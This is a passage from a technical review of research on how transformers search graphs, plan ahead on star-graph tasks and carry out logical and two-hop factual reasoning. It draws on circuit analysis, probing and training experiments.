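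Brinkmann and colleagues could not explain how their network detects that two stretches of path overlap. In the graph-search models, some attention heads do this by attending to a token whose set shares a vertex with the current set, and others by attending to the positions of vertices one step beyond the current set.

The search can also run in the opposite direction, with each vertex storing the vertices that lead to it. Saparov and colleagues tested this on 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9. In the model trained on all lookaheads, vertices on the path mostly copied from the vertex one step back in layers 1 and 2, two steps back in layer 3 and four steps back in layer 4. This is the doubling pattern run backwards from the goal. The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 seemed to search backwards in layers 1 and 4 and forwards in layers 2 and 3. Saparov and colleagues suspect that the direction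 depends on the random starting weights, but the two models also had different training data, which could explain the difference instead.

### How much the algorithm explains

Saparov and colleagues count a prompt as explained if, for every vertex on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carries information from that vertex's token to the last token. This held for 92 to 99 per cent of balanced prompts in the model trained on all lookaheads, depending on the lookahead, and for at most 5 per cent in an untrained network.

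But a model can pass this test and still fail at the search. The naive model passed on 88 per cent of prompts with a lookahead of 5, where only 26 per cent of its answers were right. The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 passed on 84 to 87 per cent of prompts at lookaheads of 17 to 19, where it was guessing. The test shows that merges bring information about the whole path to the position where the model answers. It doesn't show that the model then uses this information correctly, or rule out that it also uses another method, a possibility that Saparov and colleagues leave open. Causal scrubbing of the tree model was more demanding, because the model had to maintain its performance when everything that the hypothesis treated as irrelevant was replaced.

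The merges are also less efficient than in the chain above. In the model trained on all lookaheads, only 69 to 86 per cent of them joined the largest sets available at that layer. Training didn't require full doubling, which could cover 32 steps over six layers, because no training graph needed more than 20. Saparov and colleagues think this inefficiency explains why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 broke down soon after 14. A model that doubled its reach at every layer and could cover 12 steps would also cover 16.

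### How far one forward pass can reach

Depth limits the number of dependent steps in a forward pass, so the longest path a transformer can trace depends on how many layers it has and how much each one adds. A path of 1,000 edges would take 1,000 layers at one edge per layer, but only 11 if the traced length doubled with each layer.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) found an exact limit on the graphs a simplified transformer can solve. Each layer of this transformer stores its output in new coordinates instead of adding it to a shared vector. The model receives a list of each vertex's neighbours in an undirected graph and has to decide, for every pair of vertices, whether a path connects them. The limit depends on the graph's diameter, which is the greatest distance between any two connected vertices, measured along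 the shortest path. Ye and colleagues proved that a model with L layers can solve every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L, but that any L-layer model with non-negative weights fails on some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1.

The reason for the 3 is easiest to see with the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 wherever two vertices are neighbours and along the diagonal. An entry of its power Aᵏ is positive exactly when the two vertices are within k steps of each other. If a layer receives Aᵏ, its attention can compare all pairs of rows, which gives Aᵏ·Aᵏ, and use the result to mix the rows, which gives

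Aᵏ · Aᵏ · Aᵏ = A³ᵏ.

Each vertex attends to all vertices whose sets overlap with its own, which can be up to 2k steps away. It then adds their sets, which extend k steps further, to its own. This shortcut would fail in a directed graph, because two vertices can both lead to a third without either leading to the other.

Ye and colleagues trained simplified models that were more than 99 per cent accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart with two layers, and up to 27 steps apart with three. Both models were unreliable beyond those distances. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps.

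Having enough layers did not guarantee that a model would learn the algorithm. Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices. The models solved nearly all new graphs of the same kind but failed almost every time on two separate chains of ten vertices, where no path is longer than nine steps. Adding layers did not help. The simplified model's weights suggest a reason, since they combine a mechanism that computes powers of the adjacency matrix with one that only counts edges and predicts a connection between any two vertices with many neighbours.

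Ye and colleagues proved that the training data determines which mechanism dominates. If a connected graph has a diameter beyond the model's limit, the matrix method can't link its most distant vertices, so training strengthens the edge-counting shortcut. Disconnected graphs weaken the shortcut, because it predicts connections between their separate parts that don't exist. When the researchers removed the graphs beyond the limit from the training data, the standard two-layer model succeeded on the chains. Training only on graphs that were too easy also caused failures. A one-layer model has a limit of 3, but when trained only on graphs with diameters up to 2, it learned to handle distances of 2 and not 3.

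This fits the results on directed graphs. The naive model's training data had many graphs that six layers could handle, but very few that needed a long search. The balanced graphs needed no more than the 32 steps that doubling allows, and hard cases were as common as easy ones.

Ma and Sojoudi's construction for deeper models has the same doubling on directed graphs. Each additional layer doubles the distance over which an edge's record includes what its two ends can reach. They also show why one layer is inadequate even for looking up a vertex's only child. One attention layer can deliver at most as many bits to the output position as the number of heads times the width times the numerical precision. For the lookup in a dense graph with N vertices, this product must grow as N². With two layers, it needs to grow only about as fast as N log N, because the first layer can place both ends of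 each edge at one position, as the first layer of the tree model does.

The two-layer model that writes out its search learns to search any graph with a given number of vertices from relabelled copies of just one graph of that size, in which a short chain leads to a vertex with several dead-end children. Experiments such as those of Saparov and colleagues provide evidence that deeper models can learn the doubling through training.

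### Differences from language models

Saparov and colleagues removed the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. With the mask, as in a language model, the tokens of an edge near the start of the list could not receive information from later edges or from the goal, and two sets could merge only at the later of their two positions. Saparov and colleagues also trained models with a causal mask, which had the same trouble with larger graphs, but they did not report extracting circuits from them, so their evidence for path merging at every vertex comes only from unmasked transformers. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out that their success on star graphs also comes only from unmasked models. This matters because ordinary next-token training has difficulty with star graphs, as the next section describes.

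The input encoding was also unusual in giving each vertex name and each position its own coordinate. This let a head match names exactly and let the researchers change one coordinate without affecting another. Language models learn overlapping encodings, and a person or object in a text may span several tokens. The models with a causal mask used learned encodings and still had trouble with larger graphs, so the encoding does not explain that trouble. It is unknown whether the circuit would be as easy to find without separate coordinates.

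Training scored only one output token, which is the most important difference from language modeling for the question of planning. The model had nothing to predict at the edge-list tokens, so it could use those positions to store sets of vertices without making any scored prediction worse. A language model has to predict the next token at every position, and pre-caching for later positions competes with that. These experiments show that gradient descent can find a search algorithm when nothing competes with it and shortcuts don't work on the training data, but not that predicting ordinary text benefits enough from search for a language model to learn it.

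### Does scale help?

Saparov and colleagues conclude that making transformers larger will not produce robust search. In one experiment, they trained eight-layer models on graphs with a maximum size ranging from 8 to 50 vertices, with 14 random starts for each maximum. After 236 million examples, the share of models that had learned the task fell towards zero as the maximum graph size increased. In another experiment, they kept the maximum at 31 vertices and compared models with 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters. The larger models improved faster at first, but model size had no clear relation to how long a model took to master the task.

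Eight layers should be enough to search a graph with 50 vertices, because the lookahead is at most 24 and eight layers of doubling could cover 128 steps. The difficulty must therefore lie in learning the algorithm, but the experiments don't rule out that more training or a larger model would overcome it. The six-layer model that mastered graphs of up to 41 vertices had seen nearly four times as many examples, in batches four times as large, so some of the failed models might have needed more training. The largest model was also far smaller than a modern language model. Saparov and colleagues say that search might emerge at much larger sizes, or with a different training procedure.

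When allowed to write out intermediate steps, three-layer models learned to continue a depth-first search, but they still struggled as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples for this task but more computation overall.

A follow-up, *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025), stored the graph in the model's weights instead of the prompt. Each training example gave two vertices and whether a path led from the first to the second. Larger models did better when the graph was a grid, but improved much less when it consisted of many separate chains. In a grid, a path exists exactly when no coordinate decreases from the first vertex to the second, so a model can learn each vertex's coordinates and compare them instead of searching.

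In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested far larger models on star graphs. They trained each model on paths of a single length and asked only for the first step. A model passed at a given length if it did significantly better than guessing for at least one number of branches. By this lenient standard, an eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters handled paths of three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B handled five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, handled seven with written reasoning switched off. Scale increased the number of branches a model could handle much more than it increased their length.

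Xu and colleagues attribute the much longer searches in the earlier work to its mixture of easy and hard graphs. A model that has learned to look one step ahead can repeat that step to look further, so the easy graphs prepare it for the hard ones. If every training path has the same length, the model gets no reward until the whole search works. In their experiments, language models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet models trained on five steps went on to solve problems of up to eight, so the networks could carry out longer searches that they couldn't learn directly. A lack of easy examples doesn't explain why Saparov and colleagues' models struggled with larger graphs, since their balanced training data already included easy cases.

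## The star graph task, where next-token training fails to teach lookahead

Saparov and colleagues' models had to output only the first step of the path, a single token. A language model trains on every token of the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a kind of graph on which the later tokens don't help the model find the path, even though they show it. Models trained on these graphs learn to write valid paths, but choose the first step at random.

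### Three arms and one hard choice

The graph is a star with several arms of equal length that share only the centre node. The prompt lists the edges in random order, each pointing away from the centre, then gives the centre and the goal, which is the last node of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal. The nodes get new random names in every example, so the model can't simply memorise the graph.

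Suppose the arms are 5→12→3→9, 5→7→14→2 and 5→1→8→11, and the goal is 9. The prompt might list the edges as

14→2, 3→9, 5→1, 8→11, 5→12, 7→14, 12→3, 5→7, 1→8.

The answer is 5, 12, 3, 9. The easy way to find it is to work backward from the goal. The only edge into 9 comes from 3, and the only edge into 3 comes from 12, so the first step is 12. Brinkmann and colleagues found the same backward chaining in their tree model.

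With teacher forcing, however, the model sees the correct earlier nodes during training:

| Node to predict | Path so far | Simplest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | trace the arm back from 9 |
| 3 | 5, 12 | find the edge that starts at 12 |
| 9 | 5, 12, 3 | find the edge that starts at 3 |

Only the first prediction requires lookahead. Each of the others needs one lookup, which the pair of attention heads described by Elhage and colleagues can perform. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

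Models learn the lookup quickly. The loss on the later nodes then falls almost to zero, and those nodes stop contributing to training. This wastes useful information, because the model would need to find node 3 on its way back from 9 to 12. Guessing among the three arms gives a loss of ln 3, or about 1.1, on the first node, which is the only one still providing a training signal. Learning to look ahead would lower that loss, but it is difficult for the model to discover how.

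Bachmann and Nagarajan explain the difficulty as a search problem. Tracing an arm back takes several operations in a row, and if any of them is wrong, the prediction is no better than a guess. With |C| candidate operations for each of l steps, there are |C|ˡ combinations, and the loss is no lower for a partly right combination than for an entirely wrong one. Ten candidates and four steps make 10,000 combinations. The argument depends on its assumptions, though. For example, a network that tends to reuse the same operation at every step has far fewer combinations to search.

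At test time, a model that has learned only the shortcut might write 5, 7, 14, 2, following the wrong arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan checked this by forcing the first step onto a random arm. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95 per cent of the time. On this task, the model goes wrong at the first step and makes almost no mistakes after it. This differs from the common complaint that small errors add up in next-token prediction, where an error rate of 1 per cent per token gives a 200-token answer an 87 per cent chance of containing a mistake.

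### A failure of learning

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, the pretrained 36-layer language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent network without attention. They trained each model on 200,000 examples of one type of graph. On new graphs of the same type, with up to ten arms, all three models had an accuracy of about one divided by the number of arms, which is what guessing would achieve. The table shows GPT-2 Large's percentage accuracy under four kinds of training. Arm lengths include the centre.

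| Arms | Nodes per arm | Next-token | First node only | Placeholders | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

In reversed training, the model writes the path from the goal to the centre, so every step is a single lookup. The model's success shows that it can follow edges backwards, but not that it can do so without writing down the steps.

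The placeholder results are better evidence of hidden lookahead. In this setting, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call teacherless training, a meaningless token replaces each correct earlier node. The shortcut no longer works, so the model has to predict the whole path from the prompt. GPT-2 Large learned to do this, including choosing the first node, on three of the five graph types in the table. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected if it was working backwards. The same network can therefore represent the lookahead that next-token training failed to teach it. But the method is unreliable. The zeros mark graphs on which the model could not fit even its training data, and the small transformer succeeded only on the easiest type.

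Training on the first node alone also fails, so the model wouldn't have learned to plan from that node even without the shortcut. The shortcut does harm by letting the model predict the rest of the answer without planning, which removes training signal that might have helped.

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced both failures and proved that a transformer with a causal mask can represent a solution. The proof is a program in RASP, a language whose operations a transformer can carry out. The program is complicated because it needs different rules for connecting two edges depending on which is listed first. Frydenlund also tried shuffling whole arms instead of individual edges and putting the question before the graph. With both changes, all 11 training runs succeeded for every number of arms from two to five. But in that format,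 the first node of an arm is always the same distance before its last node, so a model can find the first node by counting back from the last.

### Training on more than the next token

Multi-token prediction trains a model with several output heads, one to predict the next token, another the token after that, and so on. The model uses only the first head to generate text. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared this objective with next-token prediction on stars with two arms of five nodes. Next-token models with 16 million parameters stayed at 50 per cent accuracy however much data they received. Predicting one additional token raised accuracy to 100 per cent with 500,000 examples.

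To find out why, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a star with two arms of three nodes. When the model is about to choose the middle node, the second head has to predict the goal, which it can copy from the prompt. This head reads directly from the first layer, so it trains that layer to attend to the goal. The second layer then only has to find the node that leads there. With next-token training, the two layers have to learn their parts together, and neither part is useful without the other. Their proof applies only to the simplified model, but a standard eight-layer transformer developed similar attention patterns on stars with five arms of five nodes.

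Multi-token prediction might have helped only by making the shortcut less useful. To test this, Huang and colleagues replaced the stars with binary trees in which the path branches at every node before the goal, so looking up an edge from the current node no longer identifies the next node. Next-token models now improved with more data and parameters, but multi-token models still did better in most settings, particularly when data or parameters were scarce. Removing the shortcut therefore accounts for only part of their advantage.

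The tree result fits with Brinkmann and colleagues' task, where learning the easy choices near the goal seems to prepare a model to trace longer paths up the tree from the goal. In a star graph, the model learns only to look up the next node from the corresponding tokens.

Huang and colleagues also tested two puzzles without graphs. In Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3 per cent with next-token training to 64.9 per cent with seven-token prediction. In 3-SAT, where the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds, accuracy rose from 10.4 to 87.5 per cent.

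Predicting the exact token several steps ahead is often too hard to provide a useful training signal. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2026) therefore proposes token-order prediction, which also trains a model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. A token that next appears d positions ahead receives the score W − d, where W is the window size. With a window of 4 in the example above, the target scores at the centre are 3 for node 12, 2 for node 3 and 1 for node 9, so all three nodes contribute to training before the model has seen the first step. An extra output layer learns the ranking and is removed after training.

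Zuhri and colleagues report that this objective solved star graphs on which next-token prediction and two forms of multi-token prediction failed. Since multi-token prediction solved Huang and colleagues' stars, its success must depend on the graphs or the training setup. The differences were much smaller on ordinary language. The 7-billion-parameter token-order model scored 57.0 per cent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 55.9 for next-token and 53.1 for multi-token models of the same size. It scored slightly below the next-token model on a set of mathematics problems.

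### Next-token training that does work

A follow-up by Frydenlund, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, kept the causal mask and next-token training but changed the examples. The unmodified task remained unlearnable even with 100 million new examples, so more data alone was not enough. Several changes each made small stars learnable:

- hiding some of the correct earlier nodes or replacing them with random ones
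- mixing arms of different lengths
- asking for a random node on the arm instead of always the last one
- training on trees with extra branches and testing on stars.

Mixing lengths and varying the target leave the shortcut fully available, so its presence can't be the whole explanation. According to the follow-up, these changes all break the hard choice into easier parts. For instance, if the question names the second node along an arm, the model can find the first with a single lookup backwards. Xu and colleagues' finding that easy graphs prepare a model for hard ones is consistent with this. None of the changes worked reliably as the arms became longer or more numerous.

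The follow-up also questions whether planning is the difficult part. In one experiment, the model first had to list the two ends of every arm, sorted by one of the ends, so the order determined which arm to work on. The model learned to sort the ends it was supposed to start from but usually failed to match them with the other ends, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. *Supervision Adulteration* concludes that reconstructing an arm from shuffled edges is harder than choosing among arms. Another experiment supports this: when the edges of each arm appeared in order, though mixed with those of other arms, standard next-token training succeeded on some graphs. But reconstructing an arm before taking the first step is itself a form of lookahead, so the failure is still relevant to planning, though the finding narrows down what the models failed to learn.

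Changing which tokens count towards the loss can also make a large difference. The earlier experiments counted only the answer. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) also counted the edge list, as ordinary language-model training would. Given up to 50 million different examples, 12-layer next-token models exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on most types of star, but the same models failed to converge when only the answer counted.

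Trainin and colleagues leave the reason open. One possible reason is that the edge list is only partly random. Every node between the centre and the end of an arm appears in two edges, so a model that tracks the nodes seen so far can predict the list better. Tracking them may be a first step towards joining the edges.

The accuracy of these models jumped twice during training. The first jump came when they had apparently mastered single lookups, and the second came after a long plateau, as they learned to choose the right arm. After training, their hidden states at the edge list grouped nodes by distance from the centre. This suggests that the models had an internal map of the graph, but Trainin and colleagues did not alter the states to test whether the choice of arm depended on it.

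They also trained diffusion models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order. These models needed far fewer examples and wrote the path backwards from the goal, which requires no hidden lookahead.

### A graph stored in the weights

Models can also succeed when the graph is in their weights instead of the prompt. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) used one very large star throughout training. In some examples, the model received a node and had to predict a neighbour, which taught it every edge in both directions. In others, it received the last node of an arm and had to produce the path from the centre. The test used arms whose complete paths had never appeared in training.

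The models found these paths even on very large graphs. This is surprising because the shortcut is still available for every node after the first, and no training example shows the steps back from the goal before the model has to choose an arm.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain it by how the models store the edges. The usual picture is a lookup table. Each node u has an essentially arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a matrix W records which nodes are neighbours. The score for v as the neighbour of u is then

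Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v).

This tells the model about single edges, so tracing an arm still takes one lookup per edge. In what they call geometric memory, the vectors themselves reflect the shape of the graph, and the score is simply

Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v).

Nodes on the same arm have similar vectors even if they never appeared together in training. The model can choose the first step with one comparison, picking the neighbour of the centre whose vector is most similar to the goal's, instead of tracing the whole path.

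Such a model can make the right choice for a distant goal without searching step by step in the forward pass, because training has already built the relevant distances into its weights. This can't happen in the original task, where the node names and their connections change with every prompt. It remains unclear why training favours the geometric arrangement over a lookup table, which fits the edges equally well.

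### What hidden states reveal about later tokens

Accuracy alone doesn't show what a model computes before it generates output. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much the hidden states at the prompt have in common with those that later determine each output token. They trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-3 model on path-finding and on an artificial grammar.

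Their method first compresses the hidden states. An auxiliary network turns all the states at the prompt, except those of the final layer, into a single code from a limited list. A second network does the same for the final-layer state behind each output token. Counting how often codes a and b occur together gives their mutual information,

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

This value is zero if the two codes are independent, and larger the more you can learn about one from the other. The researchers divide each value by the largest in the same comparison, so the results show relative changes with distance.

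In the grammar task, the shared information was highest for the first output token and fell to about a fifth of that ten tokens later. In path-finding, it did not decline steadily. On four-node paths, the prompt states contained more information about the second intermediate node than the first, a pattern that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare to working backwards from the goal. On six-node paths, multi-token training raised accuracy from 60 to 85 per cent but changed this pattern only slightly.

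Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy. When a next-token model solved a short problem, its internal states on the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path it didn't take as with the decoy. On long paths, the ratio was 1.45.

This evidence is correlational, because nobody changed the hidden states to see whether the output changed. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. The difference between the tasks may partly reflect how predictable their answers are. A path-finding prompt has only two correct answers, while a grammar allows many continuations, and each choice among them makes later tokens harder to predict. Hanna and Ameisen's sequence of even numbers raises the same problem for probes.

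The 60 per cent accuracy on long paths may also be no better than chance. In the paper's sample problem, the start also has an edge to a node on neither correct path. If the decoys generally begin at the start, a model that picked one of the three paths at random would be right about two-thirds of the time.

### From stars to ordinary text

The star graph task shows that a next-token objective can reward lookahead without training ever producing it. A perfect next-token predictor would choose the right arm every time, and the networks can represent the necessary computation. But when a local rule predicts most tokens from the correct earlier ones, the network may learn that rule and improve no further. A milder version of the problem seems to occur in three-digit addition, where Bachmann and Nagarajan found that placeholder training needed fewer examples than standard training.

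Even a transformer that predicted every next token perfectly might not hold a plan in its hidden states. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention lets a transformer look up earlier tokens whenever it needs them, so it doesn't need to gather everything relevant to the future into its current state.

It is much less certain whether similar failures are common in ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that such failures affect storytelling. The resolution of a novel's conflict may depend on a backstory that the author planned before writing the conflict. A model could learn to predict the resolution from the preceding chapters without learning to prepare for it, and then generate arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings. Frydenlund doubts that the problem extends much beyond tasks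 in which a model has to rebuild a graph from shuffled edges.

The complete failure depends on an unusual combination of conditions: the node names carry no meaning, the edges are out of order, every path in a training run has the same length, and only the answer counts towards the loss. Relaxing some of these conditions was enough for next-token training to succeed on at least small stars. Ordinary text doesn't strictly meet any of them, and it includes both easy and hard cases of preparing for a later word. The failure therefore gives little reason to expect that language models can't learn to look ahead, but the successes on modified stars don't show that they do, because that also depends on how much pre-caching helps a model predict ordinary text.

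## Reasoning from rules, facts and numbers

Searching a graph only requires following edges, while proofs, factual questions and sums require several kinds of operation. These tasks are also far more common in ordinary text than shuffled edge lists. *A Implies B* (2024) studies a logic puzzle, first in a three-layer transformer trained only on that puzzle and then in open language models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

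### A proof whose first word is the hardest

In the version for the small transformer, a puzzle looks like this:

- Rules: T implies S. D or E implies A. K implies D. P implies T. V implies E.
- Facts: K is true. V is false. P is true.
- Question: what is the truth value of A?

The model has to write the shortest proof, which here is "K true. K implies D; D true. D or E implies A; A true." The rules always form two chains. One contains an "and" or an "or", while the other, from P to S, is a plain series of implications. The rules and facts come in random order, so the model can't use their positions to find the proof.

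Continuing the proof is easy, because the next rule is the one that uses the variable just proved. Choosing the first word is much harder. To choose K, the model has to find the rule that ends in A, trace it back to K and V, identify the "or", and pick the variable that is true. If the rule used "and", the right first word would be V, because one false premise is enough to leave A undetermined.

The smallest transformer that solved every puzzle had three layers with three attention heads each, and no feed-forward parts. The researchers trained probes at the position where it writes the first word. After the second layer, a probe for the answer always picked a true variable for puzzles with an "or" and a false one for puzzles with an "and", though not always the right one. A probe on the output of the third layer's attention was right every time. Two heads in that layer attend to the rules,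 and their output shows which variables the chain starts from.

In the example, the second layer would narrow the choice to the true variables, K and P. The third layer would compare these with K and V, the variables at the start of the chain. Only K is in both pairs. The researchers consider this matching step likely but did not fully verify it. They showed that the third layer relies on the second layer's output. When they replaced the second layer's activation with one from a puzzle that differed only in having "and" instead of "or", or the reverse, accuracy fell from 100 to 71 per cent. It could not have fallen to zero, because when K and V have the same truth value, the same first words are correct with either operator.

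This partial answer may help explain why next-token training works on the logic puzzle but fails on star graphs, though nobody has tested this explanation. On a star graph, a partly correct computation is no better than a guess, whereas in the logic puzzle, a model that has learned only what "and" and "or" mean can rule out some of the variables, which lowers the loss before it has learned to follow the rules.

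*A Implies B* describes the circuit as one for planning as well as reasoning, because the model needs to work out the course of the proof before it writes the first word. That is lookahead, but there is no evidence of forward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, because the patching experiment measured the effect only on the first word, not on later ones such as D. The model could well write K and then find "K implies D" with a simple lookup, without reusing the computation that led to K.

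### The same puzzle in pretrained models

The language models were Mistral 7B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. After a few solved examples, they received a shorter puzzle with only two rules, such as "A or B implies C. D implies E". Mistral 7B correctly answered 96 per cent of the questions about the plain chain and 70 per cent of those about the "or" chain. Its mistakes on the "or" chain always began with the first word of the answer, so the researchers concentrated on that word.

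They changed one letter of the prompt, asking about E instead of C. This changes which rule applies, which fact matters and which word comes first. They then patched activations from the changed prompt into the original, one attention head at a time, and measured how far each patch moved the logits towards the other answer. A score of 1 means the patch moved them as far as changing the question would.

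Only a few heads had a large effect, and the feed-forward layers had very little. In all three models, the important heads fell into four groups that work roughly in sequence:

1. At the variable in the question, some heads attend to the rule that ends in that variable.
2. Others carry this information to the position where the answer begins.
3. From there, a third group attends to the relevant facts.
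4. The last group attends to the variable that should start the proof, which becomes the model's answer.

The most thorough tests were on Gemma-2-9B. The researchers let 13 heads work normally and replaced the activations of all other heads with those from the changed prompt. This preserved 94 per cent of the model's usual preference for the right first word. The 13 heads form four groups, and removing any one group from the set eliminated most or all of that preference, so every group is necessary.

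Another test targeted the first group of heads. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier positions to determine where to attend. Swapping the order of the two rules in the prompt changes which keys appear at which positions, but not the answer. When the researchers patched in keys from a prompt with the rules swapped, the heads in the first group had the largest effect on the answer, which is expected if they find the right rule.

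These models do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question, a pattern *A Implies B* calls lazy reasoning. They could have worked out conclusions and stored them while reading the rules, but apparently did little of this. Gemma-2-27B, which also had to solve "and" puzzles, has additional heads that respond to the words "and" and "or". Some of its fact-processing heads also affect the answer without going through the decision heads, so its steps are less strictly sequential.

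### From Dallas to Austin

The prompt of a logic puzzle contains everything the model needs, but completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires knowledge stored in the model's weights. The model can combine two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call Texas the bridge entity and each step a hop. Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a model that uses it has to represent it internally. The model could also have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, as in the example of *Frankenstein* and Mary Wollstonecraft.

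The logit lens is one way to look for the bridge entity. It applies the output matrix, which normally follows the last layer, to the residual stream vector from a middle layer. If "Texas" gets a high score, the vector probably contains information about Texas. As with a probe, the next step is to replace the vector and see whether the answer changes.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas on the path from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced these with California features from another prompt, the model output "Sacramento". The circuit also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine reasoning with a memorised association.

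The open-source library circuit-tracer, which Hanna and Ameisen use to find planning features, includes a demo of the same prompt on Gemma-2-2B. This far smaller model also has Texas features on the path to Austin, and replacing them with California features again produces "Sacramento". A small model trained on ordinary text can therefore carry out both steps in a single forward pass, but one well-chosen prompt is little evidence of how reliably it does so.

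Language models often fail at such questions even when they can answer each half separately. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) traces some of these failures to timing. In the models they studied, the early layers resolve the bridge entity and later layers handle the second hop. If the bridge entity is resolved too late, the layers that could have looked up the second fact may already have run.

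Researchers took an activation from a later layer of a model and inserted it at an earlier one, so that the model would process it again. They tried many combinations of layers for each question, and for up to 66 per cent of the questions that a model had answered wrongly, at least one combination led to the right answer. This shows that many failures do not come from missing knowledge, although no single combination would necessarily correct that many errors.

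### Why the second hop fails

Researchers seldom know which facts a pretrained model saw together during training. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. They connected 2,000 entities at random, with 20 facts about each, and trained the model on all the individual facts and on some of the two-hop conclusions that follow from them. They kept 5 per cent of the facts out of all the two-hop training examples.

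After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned nearly all its training examples but had never scored more than 9 per cent on new combinations of the other facts. With roughly 50 times as much training, its accuracy on those combinations rose to nearly 100 per cent. Such a long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing is called grokking. On combinations of the set-aside facts, its accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

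Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and patching to find the circuit behind the success. The lower layers look up the first fact and store the bridge entity at the position of the first relation, such as "state containing". The upper layers then use the bridge entity and the second relation, such as "capital of", to look up the answer.

The logit lens detected the bridge entity at the fifth layer even before grokking, but replacing the activation there hardly changed the answer. The model computed the entity but made little use of it, and the entity's influence on the answer grew only during grokking. A researcher using only the logit lens could have inferred two-hop reasoning long before the model was doing it.

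Wang and colleagues explain the change by comparing how much each method has to store. If the training data has nine two-hop conclusions for every individual fact, a model that memorises everything has to store ten items per fact. The two-hop circuit needs at most two, one copy of the fact in the lower layers and another in the upper ones. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, favours the method that stores less in the long run. If so, generalization should come sooner when there are more conclusions per fact, and it does. With 18 per fact, the model reached 97 per cent on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities while keeping the ratio constant did not have this effect.

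The need for two copies also explains why the model fails on the held-out facts. The upper layers learn a fact only if it appears as the second hop of some training example. A fact the model has seen only on its own is stored in the lower layers, which have already run by the time the bridge entity is available.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested this in a similar setup by varying each hop separately. The model eventually generalized when only the first fact was absent from two-hop training, but never when the second was absent. They also replaced the representation of the bridge entity with one that a different fact had produced for the same entity. As training went on, the model answered correctly after more of these replacements, and its accuracy on new combinations rose at the same time. It had learned a representation of the entity that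 did not depend on which fact led to it.

A second experiment found that when the model recalls an individual fact, the answer is already present by the fifth layer, and a simple linear function predicts the final activation almost perfectly. The upper layers then only have to convert the representation into an output, so training on individual facts doesn't teach them to perform the second hop. Zhang and colleagues largely fixed the failure by training the upper layers on the missing facts in the form of internal representations. They also tried a looped transformer, which generalized in all cases. It runs the same four layers twice, so the second hop can use the same stored facts as the first.

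It is less certain that grokking produces the two-hop circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examined a transformer that reuses its layers in a similar way. On familiar kinds of facts, the model used the same reasoning path before and after grokking, and a model could grok without reasoning through the circuit. At least in that architecture, prolonged training seems to connect memorised facts to a path that already exists.

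The failure also occurs in ordinary sentences. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had one friend and one enemy. The models correctly answered about 97 per cent of questions about individual facts, but almost no two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" Adding two-hop sentences about some of the people to the training text raised accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people to up to 76 per cent. Accuracy for everyone else remained at 1 or 2 per cent.

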